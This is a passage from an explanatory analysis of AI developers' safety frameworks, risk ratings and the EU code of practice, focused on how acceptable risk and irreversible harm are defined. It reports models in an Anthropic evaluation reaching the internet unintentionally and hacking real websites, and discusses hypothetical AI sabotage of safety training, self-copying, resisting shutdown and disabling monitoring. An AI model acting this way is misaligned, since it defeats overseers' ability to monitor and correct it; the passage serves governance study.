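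Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low". The blog post describes this rating as unchanged, but METR's review gives the February rating as "very low", so this rating has probably risen too. Benzinga (2026) reports that AI wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in its rating than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. On a newer test, which asks models to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, an unreleased model scored 62.8%. The company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

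Overall, according to Benzinga, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its models to society outweighed the risks.

Mowshowitz was grateful for the report, in which Anthropic disclosed much that it did not have to, but he found several of its arguments unconvincing. Anthropic relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour. Yet in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. The company noticed only when it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to rate the risk from sabotage "medium".

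He also objected that the ratings have no strict definitions. The lack of definitions matters more than whether "low" or "medium" is the better word. If "very low" meant less than one chance in 100,000 a year and "low" meant less than one in 1,000, the change in August could be anything from a slight increase to a hundredfold increase or more. Anthropic could publish such ranges without claiming to know the risk precisely, and readers could then tell what its staff had changed their minds about.

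### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Unlike the three American state laws, the code allows a developer to proceed with a model only if the developer has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

The developer first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, it must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. A developer may also include risk estimates, but the code does not require them.

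The developer must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce it before going ahead, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. It may have to withhold the model or withdraw one it has already released.

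For example, a developer could decide that a model is too dangerous to release without filters once it raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 20 percentage points. With a safety margin of five points, the developer would act at 15. A regulator could use the test result to check whether the developer had followed its rule. But a developer that chose 40 points could also comply if it could justify that threshold. The code makes it harder for companies to leave their criteria unstated, but it does not ensure that they accept similar risks.

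OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses capability tiers to define acceptable risk. The tiers follow the structure of the code, and OpenAI can measure its models against the top tier as they improve. But the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on "meaningful" help to novices, which is measurable only if OpenAI specifies what result would count as meaningful.

The tiers also describe what a model can do before anyone judges its safeguards. Under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". A model in the middle tier could therefore be acceptable or not, depending on what the leadership thinks of its safeguards.

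Harmful manipulation fits the code less well. OpenAI prefers to monitor for it after release, which may be right because an election campaign is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But the code requires developers to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and they will not yet have the monitoring results.

### How SaferAI scored the policies

The SaferAI study is the most detailed comparison of what companies have written about acceptable risk. It assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored from 0%, if their framework did not mention a practice, to 100%, if it described the practice as well as possible. The study gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and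 another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Below 10% |
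| Magic | 11% | Below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | Below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | Below 10% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of danger, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. xAI received half credit for describing a tolerance in words or scenarios because it gives figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion, but it has no equivalent for loss of control.

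OpenAI's severity figure also counted towards its score for describing a risk tolerance. The company received 10% for partly combining severity with probability, but 0% for a fully quantitative tolerance, because the figure has no probability attached. Companies also scored almost nothing for describing how they had set their tolerances, for example by consulting the public.

The researchers calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Such a company would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by copying established practices such as internal audits, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods is a reasonable excuse for weak risk estimates, but it does not explain why companies fail to consult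 anyone about how much risk to take.

The study has several limitations, most of which it acknowledges. It assessed published policies, so a company with strong but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own policy could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the promised document on its test results. The study also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model.

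Scoring also involved judgement, because there is no sharp line between a "partially" addressed criterion at 25% and a "moderately" addressed one at 50%. The researchers reduced this problem by publishing their reasons for all 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's first place does not reflect the policy's 2026 rewrite.

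The scores are best used to find gaps that the companies share, and the missing risk tolerance is one of the clearest. The criteria are deliberately demanding, so the low scores don't mean that companies are doing only a fifth of what safety requires.

### Other ratings

Rankings change when assessors look beyond the policies. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the SaferAI researchers' assessment. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. This is partly because Meta makes firmer written commitments about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind publishes more evidence of safety work.

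The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, including safety research and how companies share information. Its December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave Google DeepMind a C.

The ratings therefore differ on which companies are the most careful, but the index's summer 2026 edition and the SaferAI study both find the written limits too imprecise. A high rank in either is weak evidence that a company accepts little risk, since neither rating measures how much risk a company accepts.

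### How shifting baselines hide a rising total

Marginal comparisons can completely hide a large increase in risk, as well as small increases that add up over successive releases. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year without AI, and either of two companies' models would raise it to five in 1,000. An attacker needs only one of the models, so the second adds nothing. Each company can then truthfully report that its marginal risk, given the other's model, is zero, even though the attack is five times as likely as it would be without AI.

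Anthropic's definition partly answers this, because it refers to risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. In the example, the second company's risk is avoidable because it could withdraw its model. But the first company cannot control that decision, so the risk may seem unavoidable to it. The two companies could solve the problem only if they acted together or a regulator made them.

Comparisons with competitors can also weaken safeguards over time, in steps that may each look harmless compared with the one before. If one company removes an expensive filter, a second may conclude that keeping its own achieves little, since attackers can use the first company's model. Once the second removes its filter too, the first can cite that to justify its own decision, and a third company has two examples to follow.

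Several policies let developers judge a model's risk relative to what is already available. Meta's strictest threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides whether to release a model. Meta has the highest SaferAI score for defining a risk tolerance, even though its baseline is one of the most movable. A company can clearly describe what it wants to prevent and still make the rule's application depend on what its competitors do.

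OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would make a sudden loosening visible, but they would work less well against a series of small adjustments, each of which might not seem to increase the risk meaningfully.

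Anthropic has a rule that if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. The company does not promise to delay a model to do so.

The best reason to value Anthropic's new practice of regularly reporting absolute risk is that it should reveal a rising total that marginal comparisons miss. This works only if the ratings keep the same meaning from one report to the next. If the risk rose tenfold but staff had grown used to it, they might still consider it "low", and the published rating would not change.

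A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids part of the problem because competitors' releases cannot change it. But a single company still cannot easily estimate the risk from the whole industry, because it does not see how people misuse its competitors' models. A regulator could add up comparable figures if every developer supplied them, but it cannot add up risks that companies describe only as "low" or "acceptable".

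## Whether the thresholds reflect recoverability

The severity thresholds in company policies and American state laws are measured in people and dollars, and none is lower for permanent damage than for temporary damage. Even if every developer supplied comparable figures for the harm its models might cause, a regulator could not tell from them whether people would recover. Several policies mention irreversible harm, but as a criterion for which dangers to cover, how well to protect a model or how quickly to report an incident.

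### Size, duration and reversibility

A count of deaths or dollars measures the size of a harm. Recoverability is how fully and how quickly the people or institutions harmed can return to their earlier condition, which also depends on how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Contamination can make farmland unusable for decades before it recovers, while an explosion that lasts a second causes permanent deaths. Because every death is irreversible, it is more useful to compare disasters by whether the survivors and their institutions recover.

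A threshold based on deaths treats two attacks that each kill 2,000 people alike, even if a country can recover from only one of them. If terrorists release a nerve agent in a railway station, the city can eventually reopen the station and improve its defences. If a small group uses AI to overthrow the government and then watches every citizen so closely that nobody can ever organise against it, everyone in the country also suffers a permanent loss.

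Recovery is often partial. New Orleans rebuilt after Hurricane Katrina, but the 2020 census counted about a fifth fewer residents than the 2000 census. The population was already falling before the storm.

Financial thresholds could partly account for duration, because a lasting loss costs more. Suppose cyberattacks on two countries each cause $200 billion in damage in the first year. One country then recovers fully, while the other produces $50 billion less every year from then on. Economists usually give future losses less weight, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, this permanent loss is equivalent to about $1.7 trillion today. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in "economic damage" could include these later losses, but the company does not specify how many years to count. Discounting also gives very little weight to distant losses. At the same rate, $50 billion lost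 a century from now counts as only $2.6 billion today.

### Permanence and the scope of a policy

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 refers to lasting harm in its requirement that the harms it tracks closely be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI counts a harm as irremediable if it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The word "or" makes a great difference, because a harm needs only one of the two properties.

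| Kind of harm | Example | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and repairable | A cyberattack blacks out a region for a week | Yes |
| Immediate and beyond repair | A cyberattack destroys the only records of who owns a country's land | Yes |
| Slow and beyond repair | AI gradually takes over research until people can no longer control it | Yes |
| Slow and repairable | A chatbot gives harmful advice for months until its developer corrects it | No |

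The test excludes only the last kind. The technology news site The Decoder reported the criterion simply as "irreversible". Under that rule, the blackout would fail the test, and OpenAI would have little reason to track many of the cyberattacks it worries about.

"Irremediable" also doesn't quite mean permanent. Under OpenAI's wording, harm is irremediable if no one can prevent it once the outcome has occurred, even if society later recovers. For example, a pandemic could spread too fast to stop and kill millions, yet most countries might be back to normal five years later.

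OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category in the policy's main group in 2025, partly because it saw a "potentially irremediable" risk of AI abilities advancing too quickly to follow. But permanence alone does not put a danger in that group. A model that copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown would be extremely hard to deal with after the fact, but OpenAI placed this danger in its second group, for further research, because it thought it did not yet understand the threat well enough.

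Meta used the test first. Its February 2025 framework (Meta, 2025) defined "instantaneous or irremediable" in nearly the same words and described catastrophic outcomes as "potentially irreversible". The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps both passages and adds that some catastrophic harms fall outside the policy, for example because they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". This explanation seems stricter than the test, since a harm that people feel at once meets the test even if they can repair it.

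Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes shows how little "potentially irreversible" excludes. The list covers large-scale fraud that causes "significant financial loss", including scams in which criminals gain a victim's trust over a long period. These losses build up slowly, and banks or governments could compensate many of the victims.

Meta takes permanence much more seriously in its new section on loss of control. It defines this as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could greatly affect the real world, and being in a position where they "cannot feasibly regain" that power. A model that escaped supervision for an afternoon would not meet the definition if engineers could switch it off. Meta treats losing the ability to test AI systems before release, or to monitor them in operation, as a catastrophic outcome in itself, and assumes that catastrophic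 harm would eventually result. It does not try to list the deaths that might follow, because many may be impossible to foresee.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the purpose of these policies in similar terms. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists effects that are "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered" among the features that justify special treatment for some risks.

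Zvi Mowshowitz, who had strongly criticised Meta's version of the test, quoted a comment from OpenAI's o3 model that the requirement "looks engineered rather than principled". He thought the comment was partly unfair, because a developer has a good reason to leave out a harm that people can manage once it starts. He also worried that OpenAI's approach would delay action on some dangers until it was too late.

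The EU's code of practice treats permanence as a factor, not a requirement. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers looking for systemic risks beyond those the code names must consider several factors, including whether a risk could materialise faster than safeguards can respond and whether the damage would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". This provision may bring more risks into an assessment, but it does not specify how much more cautious a developer must be about permanent harm.

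### Permanence and safeguards

Google considers the prospects for recovery when deciding how well to protect a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) recommends security levels based on a scale from RAND. Higher levels protect a model's weights from more capable thieves.

For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, Google recommends level 2+, partly because automated defences and "social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft. It gives a similar reason for models that are very good at manipulating people, since the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, it recommends level 3, partly because a theft could weaken society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, with possible "long-lasting consequences".

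Companies do not always recommend stronger security when recovery would be difficult. Google acknowledges that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build, but it recommends only level 2+ for models that help with them. It reasons that the people who would benefit most from such a model are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. That may be true, but if one of them did obtain the weights, nobody could reliably recover every copy.

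Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes irreversibility part of its sabotage threshold, which applies when an AI system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned about systems that AI companies use widely in their own work, because these could influence how the companies train and test later models.

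The company writes that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Suppose a model secretly adds training data that teaches its successor to hide its abilities. If engineers find the data, they can delete it and retrain the successor. If they don't, the successor may help evaluate the next model, and its developers may then be unable to trust their own tests. The link between irreversibility and secrecy is useful because a company can test how well its staff detect sabotage. The link is weaker if a model copies itself to computers outside the company, since engineers might notice immediately and still be unable to remove every copy.

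Once a system reaches this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. The argument could cite limits on the model's access, reviews of its code, or evidence that the model is unable or unlikely to deceive people. The threshold therefore changes which safeguards a developer should have, but neither "substantially" nor "global catastrophe" is defined numerically. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

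In the EU, one reporting deadline also depends on whether the harm is permanent. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

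Giving a disrupted power grid priority over a death is odd, although officials may be able to limit the consequences of the disruption if they hear about it quickly. The word "irreversible" makes this rule hard to apply, because engineers can eventually rebuild almost any power station or water system. A developer also may not know whether a disruption is permanent before the two-day reporting deadline. Reading "irreversible" as "very hard to repair" would be more practical, but the code doesn't say that.

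| Text | Reference to permanence | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable" | Scope |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | None in its description of residual risk, which refers to "the scale and probability of harm" | Nothing |
| Meta, both versions | The same test, and "potentially irreversible" effects | Scope |
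| Google, 2026 | "Long-lasting consequences" of a theft | Recommended security level |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of catastrophe | Arguments and safeguards |
| EU code, identifying risks | Damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse | Scope |
| EU code, reporting incidents | "Irreversible" disruption of infrastructure | Deadline |
| State laws' definitions of catastrophic risk | None | Nothing |

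### A disaster compared with a higher chance of extinction

An example shows how much a casualty threshold can miss. In event A, a chemical attack kills 2,000 people and the city later recovers. In event B, an AI system sabotages the safety tests for its successors. Nobody dies, but the chance of human extinction rises by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive today, the expected loss from event B is:

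0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths

That is 40,000 times the number killed in event A. Yet a threshold based on actual deaths would include event A and exclude event B, whether it was set at 50 deaths or 2,000. Event B would match event A in expected deaths even if it raised the chance of extinction by only one in four million. Russell's proposed limit on extinction risk, one chance in 100 million a year, still corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year.

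Even if a regulator gave event B's 80 million expected deaths only a thousandth of their full weight, they would count as 80,000 deaths, 40 times as many as in event A. Some people would discount them because they don't think a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is as bad as 80 million certain ones. They might point out that event B has a 99% chance of not causing extinction. The calculation leaves out the loss of future generations, which would make extinction worse, and permanent losses that kill nobody, such as a dictatorship that people can never remove.

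The comparison is a weaker objection to thresholds that developers use to assess future risks. Event B could lead to extinction, which would kill far more than 50 people, so a developer that considered this outcome would find that it exceeded every casualty threshold. Under California's law, the developer might still dispute whether sabotage and an extinction many years later were a "single incident". If they were, the law would cover the risk of event B, but it would impose the same duties as for the risk of an attack that kills 51 people.

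Event B could also be reportable as an incident in California, because SB 53's rule on deception by a model applies even when nobody has been hurt, but the developer would have to notice the deception first. Among the company policies, Anthropic's sabotage threshold and Meta's section on loss of control fit event B best, because neither depends on a number of casualties.

Another reason to treat permanent harm separately is that, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, irreversible or global harm could remove the opportunity to learn from accidents, which is how older industries made their technology safer. Airlines, for example, became safer because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aircraft. After event A, a government could tighten the rules on chemicals and AI models, but if event B led to extinction, nobody would be left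 to learn from it.

### Severity tiers

One remedy is to replace a single threshold with several. A law could require a basic assessment for risks of more than 50 deaths, an outside review for risks of more than 10,000 and government approval for risks of more than ten million. It could also set a lower maximum likelihood for each higher tier, as an F-N diagram does.

Google already uses two severity tiers, neither defined by a number. It added the lower tier in April 2026 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Models in both tiers need safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but only those in the upper tier need a safety case.

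Courts and companies could apply numerical tiers fairly easily because they would only have to compare numbers. However, the tiers would still measure the size of the harm rather than recoverability. An attack that killed 20,000 people and was followed by full recovery would rank above event B, unless assessors counted the extinction that came after event B.

Even the highest tier could include disasters that differ in whether humanity could recover. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. With today's population, the wars would kill about 7.9 billion and eight billion people, so a scale based on deaths would place them close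 together, even though the first would leave 80 million survivors who might rebuild.

### A separate test for irreversible harm

A policy could keep its casualty threshold and also require stronger safeguards if a model might contribute to widespread harm that people could not feasibly undo, however few died at first. This would cover event B without requiring anyone to compare it with event A.

The test would need a word like "widespread", because minor harms can also be irreversible. For example, nobody can fully withdraw an embarrassing photograph once thousands of people have copied it. The test would also need a time limit, because a harm that takes five years to repair is very different from one that takes 500, but both are reversible in principle.

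The main difficulty is measuring recoverability. Officials can count deaths after an attack, but they may not know for decades whether a society has recovered. Recovery also depends on later decisions and inventions. Early in 2020, for example, nobody knew how soon COVID-19 vaccines would be available or how well they would work.

Developers could still look for signs that recovery would be difficult, such as a harm that would keep spreading without further human action or would damage the institutions people need to repair it. A computer virus that shuts down factories may spread by itself, but engineers can restore the machines. A self-copying AI system that could also disable its developers' monitoring would be more worrying on both counts. Google already reasons in roughly this way about social adaptation and the speed of harm.

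A stronger objection is legal uncertainty. A company can plan around a threshold of 50 casualties, but it cannot be sure how a court would interpret "no feasible way to undo". Such wording can cause trouble when a developer has to act quickly, as with the EU's two-day deadline for reporting "irreversible" disruption. A legislature could reduce the problem by using the test only for risk assessments, where a developer has time to explain its reasoning, and keeping simple counts for incident reports and fines. It could also list specific events, such as losing the ability to shut down a model, instead of defining permanence in general terms.

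### Weights for lasting loss

A more ambitious approach would combine immediate and permanent harm in one score:

harm score = immediate deaths + (chance of permanent loss × weight given to that loss)

If the weight for extinction is eight billion, one point for each person alive, event A scores 2,000 and event B scores 80 million. A regulator could raise the weight to include future generations or lower it to reflect doubts about such calculations. It could also set a weight for permanent dictatorship, though people would disagree greatly about the number.

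The score would depend almost entirely on the chance of permanent loss, its least certain part. If another analyst thought that event B raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100, its score would fall to 800, below event A's. Nobody could tell from accident records which analyst was right, and a company would have a strong incentive to prefer the lower estimate.

Weights could also be used to justify harm. Suppose a developer claimed that releasing its model would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, for instance by keeping a more careless competitor out of the lead. Under the formula, the release would count as saving 80,000 expected lives, enough to outweigh 40 attacks like event A. The claim might be little better than a guess, but a regulator would struggle to disprove it. Weights may help researchers compare dangers, but they are a poor basis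 for deciding what a company may do. The separate test is safer in this respect, because a company could not use a speculative benefit to offset deaths.

### Whether a low casualty threshold is enough

Supporters of the current thresholds could reply that these changes are unnecessary. Any event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, and small and large attacks require many of the same abilities. A developer that looks carefully for risks of 50 deaths should therefore find most of the ways its model could contribute to a much larger disaster involving weapons or cyberattacks.

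This argument works best for California's figure of 50 and less well for OpenAI's figure of thousands, because more warning signs could fall below the higher threshold. It also applies only to which dangers developers examine, not to how much effort they spend on each. If a developer lists ten equally likely dangers, nine that could each kill 100 people and one that could end humanity, it should not divide its attention equally among them.

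The argument is weakest for harms that have no deadly early stage. Sabotage of safety research, or AI research that accelerates beyond human control, might kill nobody until it was too late to correct. The gradual loss of people's power to remove their government might never cause a mass casualty event. California's list of covered conduct and its single-incident rule make some of these cases even harder to include. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to ten, or even to one, would make almost no difference to these harms.
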